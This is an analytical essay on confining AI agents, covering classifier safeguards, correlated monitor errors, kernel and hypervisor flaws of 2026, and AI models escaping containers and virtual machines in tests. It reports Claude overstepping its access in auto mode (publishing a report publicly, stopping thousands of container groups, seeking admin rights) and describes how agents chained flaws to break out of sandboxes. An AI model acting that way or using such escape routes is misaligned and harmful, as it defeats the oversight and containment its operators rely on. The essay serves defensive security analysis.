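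Anthropic gives three examples from its own staff's use of auto mode. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers, which would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, it was asked for read-only access to billing data and sought a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked all three attempts, which a hypervisor would have allowed because each used access that the agent legitimately had.

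Crude rules are a poor substitute for this kind of judgement. In the *StepShield* tests, a detector that looked for fixed patterns caught 86% of bad cases but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. This is consistent with the findings of Hong and colleagues, whose rules were exact statements about particular tools. Fixed checks work well when a developer can state precisely what is forbidden, but poorly if the developer has to guess at intentions.

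Sometimes no fixed boundary is available. An agent asked to repair a production database needs access to it, so a sandbox that blocked access would also block the repair. Anthropic says the model layer has to take over in such cases, which is the purpose of auto mode. But a classifier that relies on the user's intent offers little protection when the user has pasted in an attacker's request, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

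### Why a second classifier adds less than expected

Companies often stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the general formula. For two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

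where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated, and 1 when the safeguards miss exactly the same attacks.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested AI models on 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Two models each missed 10.5% of the actions. Using both halved the misses to 5.2%, but independent errors would have reduced them to 1.1%. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between the two models' errors.

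Pairing one of these models with 174 fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either model, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Yang also found that adding rules for cloud services cut the rules' misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three models had missed. A safeguard's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards.

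The rules' developers had tuned them on some of the test cases, which gave the rules an advantage. The rules missed 52.9% of a separate set of cases. On another set, where every safeguard missed most of the cases, the rules and the models made many of the same errors. No one in the study tried to get past both layers. An attacker who knows the rules can avoid them and then try to get past the model, so the 1.3% figure does not apply to deliberate attacks. EchoLeak's discoverers got past Microsoft's defences one at a time in a similar way.

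Overlapping errors are an old problem in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. AI models often learn from similar data, and the paper cites evidence that their errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

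A guard model can also miss the same harmful requests as the model it protects. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested four guard models on harmful requests, with each guard set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. In the hardest version of the test, the guards caught 26% to 63% of the requests that the protected model refused, but only 4% to 55% of those it answered. A guard is needed for the requests the model answers, so an overall detection rate overstates the guard's usefulness.

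Karne then combined the guards with three monitors that read the protected model's internal state. On 344 requests that the model did not reliably refuse, the best single guard missed 153. The best pair missed 108, but its false-alarm rate rose to 1.8%. The single guard missed 116 when Karne loosened its threshold to match that false-alarm rate, so most of the pair's gain came from flagging more prompts. All seven guards and monitors together missed 184 when Karne held their combined false-alarm rate to 1%, because each had to use a stricter threshold.

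### Does retraining harden a classifier?

Retraining can produce large gains. Karne retrained one guard on reworded versions of harmful and harmless requests, and its detection rate rose from 24% to 89% on requests the model would answer. The improvement carried over to benchmarks the guard had not seen. But some training mixes made it flag more harmless text, and one obvious remedy undid the gains on those benchmarks.

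Auto mode has also improved after being tested with attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

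If the old version missed 12 attacks in 100, the new one would catch 6 of those but miss about 2 of the other 88, losing about a third of the gain. Repairs to ordinary code can also introduce new flaws, but developers can usually trace a flaw to a particular change and undo that change while keeping the original fix. With a classifier, they can only measure whether the new version is better overall.

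A classifier can get worse even when nobody changes it. Some guards are probes, small classifiers that read the internal state of the model they protect, so their scores can shift when the developer updates that model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the underlying models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

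The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the problem. Where Shire and Kim tried it, resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts restored the intended false-alarm rate. The reset takes little effort, but someone has to repeat it after every update and keep attackers from tampering with the stored prompts.

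## Hypervisors and kernels under AI-driven bug hunting

A kernel or hypervisor should get safer as its developers fix flaws, whereas a retrained classifier can be worse than the version it replaces. Anthropic's engineers relied on this long history of fixes in May 2026 when they wrote that the standard primitives had held. People and fuzzers had done most of the searching for those flaws. During 2026, AI models became good enough to search the same code again, and researchers published several new ways to escape containers and virtual machines.

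On Linux, a hypervisor usually has two parts. KVM, part of the Linux kernel, manages the processor and memory of each virtual machine. A separate program, often QEMU, simulates devices such as disks and network cards. QEMU supports a huge range of devices. Firecracker, a much smaller alternative from Amazon, supports only a few, but it still depends on KVM. Engineers call the virtual machine the guest and the computer that runs it the host.

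### Six flaws and their finders

The table lists six prominent flaws from 2026. Two require nested virtualization, a setting that lets a guest run its own virtual machines.

| Flaw | Component | In the code since | Finder | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | Linux kernel | 2017 | Theori, with AI | Ability to run code on the machine, even in a container |
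| Dirty Frag (two CVEs) | Linux kernel | 2017 and 2023 | Hyunwoo Kim | Ability to run code on the machine, even in a container |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | KVM on Intel and AMD | 2010 | Hyunwoo Kim | Root in the guest, and nested virtualization |
| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | KVM on Arm | 2024 | Hyunwoo Kim | Control of the guest's kernel |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | KVM on Intel and AMD | 2020 | Hyunwoo Kim | Control of the guest's kernel, and nested virtualization |
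| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker | Version 1.13.0 | Anthropic | Root in the guest and an optional setting, plus further conditions to do more than crash Firecracker |

Copy Fail and Dirty Frag give an attacker root access on a Linux machine. Containers offer little protection because they share the host's kernel. The three KVM flaws let someone who controls a guest take over the host, along with every other guest on it.

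AI clearly helped to find one of the six. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) reports that Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, already suspected a weakness in how the kernel's cryptography code handled certain files. Theori gave that hint to its AI tool, Xint Code, and about an hour later the scan's most serious result was the Copy Fail bug. The hour understates the effort, because it followed Lee's earlier work on the same part of the kernel, but Bugcrowd, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes, stressed the single prompt and the single hour.

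Kim found all three KVM escapes. Kim's *ITScape* and *Zapscape* do not mention AI, though Kim may still have used it. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) states that Anthropic reported the Firecracker flaw, but not whether a model found it. So AI is not known to be responsible for most of these discoveries, and a skilled person could still find serious hypervisor flaws in 2026.

Januscape went unnoticed for 16 years, and Google paid $250,000 for it, as Ars Technica reported in *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). It had worked as a zero-day in kvmCTF, Google's contest for breaking out of KVM, according to Kim's announcement on Openwall. Copy Fail, Zapscape and the older half of Dirty Frag had also lasted longer than the four-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found. Well-known flaws are not a representative sample, but these show that KVM and the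 kernel around it still contained serious ones after years of expert attention.

Users had much more time to react to Copy Fail than to Dirty Frag. Theori reported Copy Fail on 23 March, kernel developers added a fix on 1 April, and Theori published the flaw on 29 April. Dirty Frag became public on 7 May after its agreed secrecy period broke down, when the security company Tenable was still expecting patched kernels. The blogger Flatreaud points out that the stopgap for Copy Fail, which switched off one part of the kernel, did not protect against Dirty Frag.

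### What Mythos Preview found in old code

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a month of tests on widely used software. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They had each copy of the model focus on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws, and then had another copy check the reports.

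| Where the flaw was | Age | What it allowed | Did the model build a working attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD's networking code | 27 years | Crashing the machine from a distance | A crash only |
| FreeBSD's file-sharing server | 17 years | Full control from anywhere on the internet | Yes |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | 16 years | A small amount of memory corruption | No, and the researchers thought it would be hard |
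| Linux kernel, several flaws open to remote attack | Not stated | Memory corruption | No, despite several thousand scans |
| Linux kernel, flaws open to local users | Not stated | Root from an ordinary account | Yes, in nearly a dozen cases |
| An unnamed virtual machine monitor | Not stated | Memory corruption on the host from inside a guest | No |

The OpenBSD flaw dates from 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's study of that system begins, and it stayed hidden for two decades after the study ended. Mythos Preview found it during a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Many companies and many attackers can afford a search on this scale.

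The virtual machine monitor, the program that manages a guest and its devices, is the closest of these to a sandbox boundary. It was written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in the unsafe code that such a program still needs to deal with hardware. The flaw could easily have let a guest crash the host's software, but the model couldn't turn it into an escape. The description resembles the Firecracker flaw, which AWS published on the same day with thanks to Anthropic, though neither document confirms that they are the same flaw. Firecracker is written in Rust, and its flaw also let a guest write outside the permitted memory.

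The Linux results suggest that layered protections still help. Carlini and colleagues attribute the failure of the remote attacks to the kernel's layers of defence. But local attacks succeeded by combining two, three or four flaws, each of little use alone. The researchers expect hard barriers to remain important, but they expect protections that only make an attack tedious to lose value, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly.

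The gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it has narrowed. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, built working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Outsiders could not check most of Mythos Preview's other results in April because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Security contractors did review 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

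Several of the old flaws became dangerous only after a later change. The FFmpeg mistake dates from 2003 but was harmless until developers reorganised the code in 2010. Copy Fail needed three changes, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each of which Im considers reasonable by itself. Old code can therefore become less secure without anyone editing the faulty lines, and a reviewer who checks only the new lines may miss the problem.

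### Trail of Bits' virtual machine

In August 2026 a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits tested a hypervisor using early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model. The researcher asked the model to break out of a virtual machine of the kind they normally use as a sandbox. To succeed, the model had to read a file on the host, which ran KVM and QEMU on Debian 12. That is an older version of Linux that still receives security updates. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes what happened as the researcher updated the software.

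| Software on the host | What the agent exploited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 with an out-of-date kernel | Januscape, using an exploit the agent wrote itself | The host froze after about an hour |
| Debian 12 with its latest kernel | Two flaws in libslirp, which gives virtual machines a network connection | Escape |
| The same Debian system, with QEMU and libslirp rebuilt from their latest source code | Three zero-days and one known flaw, spread across QEMU, KVM and libslirp | Escape |

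Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the agent completed only two. The researcher has "no doubt" that the agent would have got the Januscape exploit working with more revision, which is plausible but wasn't tested. The crash was still a hypervisor failure, because on a shared server it would have taken every other customer's virtual machine offline.

Each update closed the route the agent had just used, so it had to find another. The libslirp flaws already had fixes, but Debian 12 had not included them, and one of the flaws had no CVE number. After the researcher rebuilt QEMU with only the features the machine needed, the agent worked for about 12 hours, abandoned several approaches and then combined four flaws. The host still used Debian's kernel, which lacked a KVM fix that the kernel's developers had made without recognising it as a security fix.

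Some defences stopped the agent. It found a known flaw in the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what each program can access, kept it from reaching the file. It also found a flaw in QEMU's display code but couldn't use it, because the virtual machine's display had been removed as an unneeded feature.

The set-up gave the agent advantages that a hijacked agent might lack. It ran outside the virtual machine and logged in to it, so it could keep running if the virtual machine crashed. The researcher restarted the host by hand whenever it froze. The host also had some protections against processor flaws turned off, though the agent found attacks using those flaws too unreliable. The test used one computer and one model, so it shows that such escapes are possible but not how often they would succeed elsewhere.

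The researcher also tried the agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the host again, through Linux kernel flaws already fixed in the latest source, but it didn't escape. The researcher thought it might have escaped with more time, but called Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target".

### Containers and a company network

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a larger test that covers containers. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), built 18 containers and deliberately put a known weakness in each. Four weaknesses were in the software that manages groups of containers, eight were in the software that runs a container or in its settings, and six were in the kernel. The model had to escape the container and read a file outside it.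 Each container ran inside a virtual machine so that a model that escaped would still be confined.

The researchers gave each model five tries at every task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both escaped in about half of their runs. Many of those runs cost around a dollar. The models did well on careless settings that a professional could exploit in under half an hour. They succeeded 40% of the time on medium-difficulty tasks, and neither solved any task in the two hardest groups.

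Within two months Mythos Preview had solved all 18 tasks at least once. Marchand and colleagues compare this with a 56% success rate for Opus 4.5, but that figure is the share of runs that succeeded. By the same measure, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 84% of its runs, failing 14 of 90. In all 14 failures the sandbox stopped responding. Mythos Preview also had 40 times the token budget, the limit on how much text a model can process.

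Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because, in real use, it would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. By that rule, Trail of Bits' first attempt also failed.

Every container in the benchmark had a planted weakness, so the results don't show that these models can break out of a well-configured, fully patched one. The benchmark also didn't test hypervisors. But the models found four routes that the researchers hadn't intended, including default login details for the surrounding virtual machine, which an agent could use without needing a hypervisor flaw.

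AISI's December test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with no planted route and with stronger security controls than its earlier networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last one.

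Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the attacker: the models' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

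A company network offers many more ways in than a single hypervisor, so this result doesn't measure how often models can escape hypervisors. It does show that a capable model no longer needs someone to leave a known vulnerability in place. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on tests that require finding zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the Elite ones.

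### Boundaries that held

*Dirty Frag*, by ShivamNayak11, describes an unusually direct comparison between a container and a virtual machine. Declaw, a company that sells sandboxes for AI agents, ran the same public Dirty Frag exploit in both. In a Docker container with seccomp enabled, an ordinary user became root in under two seconds and could read the host's password file. In a Firecracker virtual machine, the exploit also worked, but only against the guest's own kernel, and every attempt to reach the host failed. Declaw had made the guest the easier target by starting the test there as root, with an unpatched kernel and seccomp off.

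Declaw had a commercial reason to publish this result, since its own sandboxes use Firecracker. The exploit also attacks whichever kernel it runs on, so there was no reason to expect it to cross a hypervisor unaided. The comparison is useful because it shows the extra step a hypervisor adds for an attacker. One kernel flaw was enough to reach the host from a container, but an attacker in the Firecracker guest would have needed another flaw, in KVM or in Firecracker itself.

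That extra flaw became easier to find over the summer. When ShivamNayak11 wrote the post, Google's KVM contest had produced only one public demonstration of an escape. By August, Kim had published three KVM escapes and recommended Dirty Frag as the kind of flaw an attacker without control of the guest could combine with them.

Seccomp was running in Declaw's container, but Docker's filter, rather than the seccomp mechanism itself, was too permissive and allowed every system call the exploit needed. For Copy Fail, Im and Bugcrowd both recommended a seccomp rule that blocks access to the affected part of the kernel. Such a rule works only if someone adds it in time. According to Bugcrowd, gVisor and Firecracker were not exposed even without it, because code inside them doesn't use the host's kernel directly.

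Some of the conditions for exploiting the KVM flaws protect more than others. Requiring root in the guest protects little on a public cloud, where customers normally have root on their own machines. An agent may start as an ordinary user, but SharedRoot showed that it can gain root through a flaw in the guest's kernel.

An exploit that needs nested virtualization faces a stronger obstacle, because the host's owner can switch that feature off. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* explains that nested virtualization brings an older part of KVM back into use, and that Januscape is in that part. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* lists disabling the feature as a remedy, and it was already off by default in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7. The Hacker News (2026) advised owners of machines that offer nested virtualization to untrusted guests to install the fix for Zapscape as well. Few agents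 need to run virtual machines inside their sandbox, so most companies would lose little by disabling nested virtualization. But doing so would not have stopped ITScape, which doesn't need it, or the libslirp escape from Trail of Bits' machine.

### Do the same tools help defenders?

These discoveries don't show that a company would be safer with new code. An AI model that can find a 16-year-old flaw in KVM can presumably find flaws faster in a proxy written last month, because nobody has yet removed the easy ones. The flaw-survival model also implies this, but it remains a prediction because none of the tests above gave an AI model equal time on an old hypervisor and a new proxy.

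Carlini and colleagues also argue that AI will eventually favour defenders. They compare it with fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which are now a standard way to protect open-source software. Developers can use AI models to fix flaws before releasing a program, an advantage attackers don't have. This would also weaken the case for old components, because AI models could search a new program in a few days, a task that once took people years.

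The comparison with fuzzers has limits. Finding flaws now takes much less effort, but developers still have to check each report, write a fix and get it onto users' machines. Anthropic's bug-finding project has already built up a large backlog. Until the fixes reach users, anyone with a similar model may find the same flaws.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, since it points to the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and built working attacks from more than half of them. In *MAD Bugs*, the security company Calif asked Claude to look for ways to escape a virtual machine in UTM, a Mac program that includes its own copy of QEMU. With about a dozen short prompts, Claude built an escape using a flaw that QEMU's developers had fixed in version 11.0.0 but not in the version 10 series that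 UTM used. Calif couldn't tell whether Claude had found the flaw by itself or worked backwards from the fix.

Defenders gain most from AI when they control every step from finding a bug to installing the fix. A cloud provider can fix its hypervisor and restart its own servers, but a company that runs agents on employees' laptops has to wait for each program's maker to include the fix and then for employees to install it.

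AI searches are also less certain to fix a wrong specification, which was the problem with Cowork's allowlist. Mythos Preview found many logic flaws, including ways to skip a login, by comparing what code did with what it was meant to do. But these findings are harder to verify than memory errors, and a human or model reviewer needs the intended rule to check the code against. A model that checked whether Cowork's proxy followed its allowlist would have found nothing wrong.

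### Hardened designs and installed versions

People use "hardened" both for a design that has withstood years of attack and for a particular installation whose owner has patched it and removed unnecessary features. The evidence from 2026 is stronger for the first kind of hardening than for the second. Declaw's Firecracker guest ran an unpatched kernel, but the host was still protected from Dirty Frag because the guest and host did not share a kernel. A fully patched container host would have been exposed until a fix existed.

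A good design doesn't make every installation secure, though. Trail of Bits attacked the same combination of KVM and QEMU in three states, and the agent either escaped or froze the host each time. A virtual machine's advantage over a container didn't help when the network library beside it had a known flaw. *AI Code Sandboxes* makes a similar distinction. It compares five products built on three kinds of isolation, and attributes differences between products of the same kind to the products themselves rather than the underlying design.

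Installing every official security update may not be enough either. The agent in Trail of Bits' test exploited bugs whose fixes Debian had not adopted, in some cases because nobody had labelled them as security fixes. Trail of Bits recommends a version of Linux that adopts changes quickly. This exposes users to new code sooner, but the researcher's experience suggests that waiting for fixes is now the greater risk for a machine confining a capable agent.

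New code made Firecracker more vulnerable. Version 1.13.0 added support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. That code contained CVE-2026-5747, which exposed only users who had turned PCI on. The same change added a component that made ITScape reachable on Arm computers. *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) found that versions up to 1.12.1 lacked this component, while every later version created it whether or not the user wanted PCI.

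Nanos co-founded NOFire, which promotes a rival program called urunc that uses a seccomp filter to block the component. When Nanos removed the filter, ITScape became reachable in urunc too. The flaw was in KVM, so a host with a patched kernel was safe whichever version of Firecracker it ran. But no patch existed before June 2026, and an Arm server that moved from Firecracker 1.12.1 to 1.13.0 became exposed. Firecracker's list of changes didn't mention the new component, so the server's owner could not have learned of the exposure there.

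## Where to spend limited review effort

Most companies that run agents have more security code than their reviewers can read closely. The component most likely to fail isn't always the best one to review, because its failure may do little damage or further review may find little. A simple model combines these three factors.

### Dividing 100 hours

If a component has a probability p of failing in the next year, and a failure would cause a loss of L, its expected loss is p times L. If reviewers spend h hours on the component, the probability falls to p·e^(−kh), where k is the rate at which review removes risk. Halving the probability takes about 23 hours of review when k is 0.03 and nearly 700 hours when k is 0.001.

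After h hours of review on a component, the next hour saves about p·L·k·e^(−kh). The first hours should go to the component with the highest p·L·k, which is the saving per hour before any review. Each hour spent there reduces what the next one saves, until another component offers the same saving. From then on, reviewers should split their time to keep the two savings equal, because if one were higher, moving an hour to that component would lower the total loss. A component gets no time if its p·L·k stays below what an hour still saves elsewhere.

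These made-up figures describe a company with 100 hours to spend.

| Component | p | L | k | Expected loss | Saving from the first hour | Hours | Expected loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 0.30 | 10 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.09 | 57 | 0.55 |
| File-sharing code | 0.20 | 10 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 43 | 0.55 |
| Hypervisor | 0.05 | 50 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.0025 | 0 | 2.5 |

The first 13.5 hours all go to the proxy. At that point, another hour on either the proxy or the file-sharing code reduces the expected loss by only 0.06. The remaining hours go equally to the two. The total expected loss falls from 7.5 to about 3.6.

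Another hour of review on either custom component would still save about 0.016, more than six times as much as an hour on the hypervisor, even though the hypervisor now accounts for 2.5 of that 3.6. A company that ranked its components by remaining risk would therefore make the mistake of reviewing the hypervisor next. Spending all 100 hours on the hypervisor would have saved only 0.24.

Nobody has measured p, L and k for a real agent's defences, but the answer doesn't depend on their exact values. The hypervisor would still get no review hours if its p·L·k were six times the estimate. The formula probably overstates the value of long reviews, because reviewers find the easy flaws early and Brady and colleagues' model implies that the rest take much longer to find. The formula also treats every failure as separate, whereas SharedRoot needed both a kernel flaw and a broad file share.

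### When the hypervisor deserves the time

Suppose the company raises its estimate of the hypervisor's p from 0.05 to 0.30 because of the kernel and hypervisor flaws of 2026. The hypervisor's expected loss rises to 15, three-quarters of the total. But its p·L·k is only 0.015, just below the 0.016 that an hour of review still saves elsewhere, so it gets no review. Evidence that a component is riskier than expected justifies reviewing it only if the review is likely to help.

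AI tools can change that ranking. If they also raise the hypervisor's k tenfold, to 0.01, its p·L·k becomes 0.15 and it moves ahead of the proxy.

| Change to the original figures | Proxy hours | File-sharing hours | Hypervisor hours | Expected loss before review | Expected loss after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 43 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| Hypervisor's p rises to 0.30 | 57 | 43 | 0 | 20 | 16.1 |
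| Hypervisor's p rises to 0.30 and its k to 0.01 | 12 | 0 | 88 | 20 | 10.3 |
| Only the hypervisor's k rises, to 0.01 | 48 | 35 | 17 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Every component's k rises tenfold | 14 | 13 | 73 | 7.5 | 1.3 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since a tool that speeds up hypervisor review should also speed up proxy review. Raising every k tenfold has the same effect as having 1,000 hours instead of 100. The proxy still comes first, but reviewers finish most of the useful work on the custom code within about 27 hours and can spend the remaining time on the hypervisor.

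A hypervisor's maker should also spend more effort reviewing it than its users do. Amazon or Google would lose far more than any one customer would if a flaw let guests take over its servers, and its specialists find hypervisor flaws faster than a customer's staff would. Google's payment for Januscape therefore makes sense, although few of its customers would gain by searching KVM for flaws themselves.

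Customers should still check how they have set up the hypervisor. Someone can find out in an hour or two which folders it shares and whether nested virtualization is on. These settings have a high k even when the hypervisor's code has a very low one, so they belong on a separate line of the table.

### Changing the design instead

Measures other than review can also reduce the expected loss. The next table shows how the 100 hours would be divided if each measure were added on its own to the original example. The assumed effects of these measures are also made up.

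| Measure added to the review | Assumed effect | Expected loss after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.6 |
| Second, independent proxy | An attack must get past both, so the proxy's p falls from 0.30 to 0.09 | 3.1 |
| Removing the file-sharing code | Its risk disappears | 2.6 |
| Faster patching of the hypervisor | Its p falls from 0.05 to 0.025 | 2.3 |
| Less within reach after an escape | The hypervisor's L falls from 50 to 10 | 1.6 |

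Limiting what an escape can reach is the best option here because it lowers the large risk that review barely reduces. For example, the company could run the agent on a separate machine that holds no passwords or customer data. Even if the move took 40 of the 100 hours, the expected loss would fall to about 2.5. Moving the agent would also limit the damage from flaws nobody has found yet.

Faster patching helps only with flaws that already have fixes. Patching also takes more work now because there are many more fixes to install. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux project. The June 2026 total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Some of the increase may reflect greater interest in bug hunting rather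 than better tools.

Removing a component is the only measure that leaves less code to maintain, but users who still need it may turn to a riskier substitute, such as emailing files to themselves. After its July incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research environment but kept a similar service for some work.

The second proxy helps least in this example, partly because review has already made the first one much safer. Its value also depends on the two failing independently. If their failures had a correlation of 0.4, the chance of both failing before review would be about 0.17 instead of 0.09. A correlation of that size is plausible, since separate teams wrote the proxies in Claude Code and Docker and both had similar hostname flaws. A different kind of filter in a different place would probably share fewer failures with the first proxy.

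### Using code changes to find weak spots

A component's history of changes is one of the better clues a reviewer can use to estimate p before anyone has found a flaw. Nagappan and Ball, in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), tested this on Windows Server 2003 by comparing the original release with its first service pack, a large bundle of updates. The comparison covered 2,465 compiled programs and libraries with about 45 million lines of code.

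For each of these they calculated eight measures of relative change, such as the share of lines added or altered and the share of files changed. Together the eight measures explained 81% of the variation in defects per thousand lines, while absolute figures, such as the total lines changed, explained only 5%. The researchers then fitted the formula to two-thirds of the programs and used it to predict defect rates in the rest. The predicted ranking closely matched the actual one, with a correlation of 0.93.

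The result probably overstates how well change predicts new defects. A service pack contains many bug fixes, so some programs may have changed a lot because they were already buggy. Several of the measures are also divided by program size, as is the defect rate, and this shared divisor tends to make them rise and fall together. The study also counted defects of every kind, in one very large system. *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (Nagappan, Ball and Zeller, 2006), a later study of five Microsoft systems, found that complex code failed more often, but that no single set of complexity measures predicted failures best in all five. A company therefore can't simply use another product's formula.

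Even so, recent change is a more useful guide than a component's age. Nagappan and Ball cite earlier work by Graves and colleagues in which large and recent changes contributed most to a module's expected faults. The agent products fit this pattern. Version 2.1.63 of Claude Code introduced a new way to bypass its trust prompt, and version 1.13.0 of Firecracker added the code that contained CVE-2026-5747. A reviewer who treated Firecracker as old and settled would have missed that flaw, but looking for the parts that had changed most since the last review might have led them to the right code.

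### How much AI adds to a review

AI models have become much better at finding software flaws. The best results on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service will regularly scan open-source projects that sign up, for free.

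But finding a flaw doesn't lower p until users install a fix. Anthropic (2026) shows on its disclosure dashboard how many of its models' findings had reached each stage by 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

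The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The rate for unreviewed findings could be lower, because Anthropic prioritizes the most severe ones. The confirmed flaws include some that maintainers already knew about or don't plan to fix. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without this outside check.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, noted in May that the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes. By November, the share with a known fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Before sending a project large batches of reports, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace its maintainers can sustain. That is considerate, but it also leaves flaws the company knows about open for longer.

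A company that reviews its own proxy doesn't have to wait for anyone else's fix, which is another reason k tends to be higher for custom components than for software somebody else maintains.

The dashboard also lists CVE-2026-5747, the Firecracker flaw, as found by Claude models. AWS had credited only Anthropic, so the listing is clearer evidence that AI can find serious flaws in virtual machine software. The dashboard also includes two Linux kernel flaws that gave ordinary users more control than they should have had, and a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers.

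About 70% of the CVEs on the public list are memory errors, which are relatively easy to confirm because a tool can detect when a program writes to memory it shouldn't touch. Docker's twelve sandbox flaws were all logic errors, which are harder to spot automatically. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines these as behaviour that conflicts with a program's unwritten rules. The paper tested four ways of searching for them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. A company can therefore use AI to review a new proxy without an elaborate set-up, but success rates on memory errors may not carry over to logic errors.

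### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification replaces a search for flaws with a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. It used to be far too slow for most software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The work started from fuzz tests that the libraries already had. A fuzz test shows only how a library handles the inputs that were tried, so Claude had to prove that each compiled test program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Rocq, a proof checker, then verified every step, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. The project covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash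 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs are about 180 million lines long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

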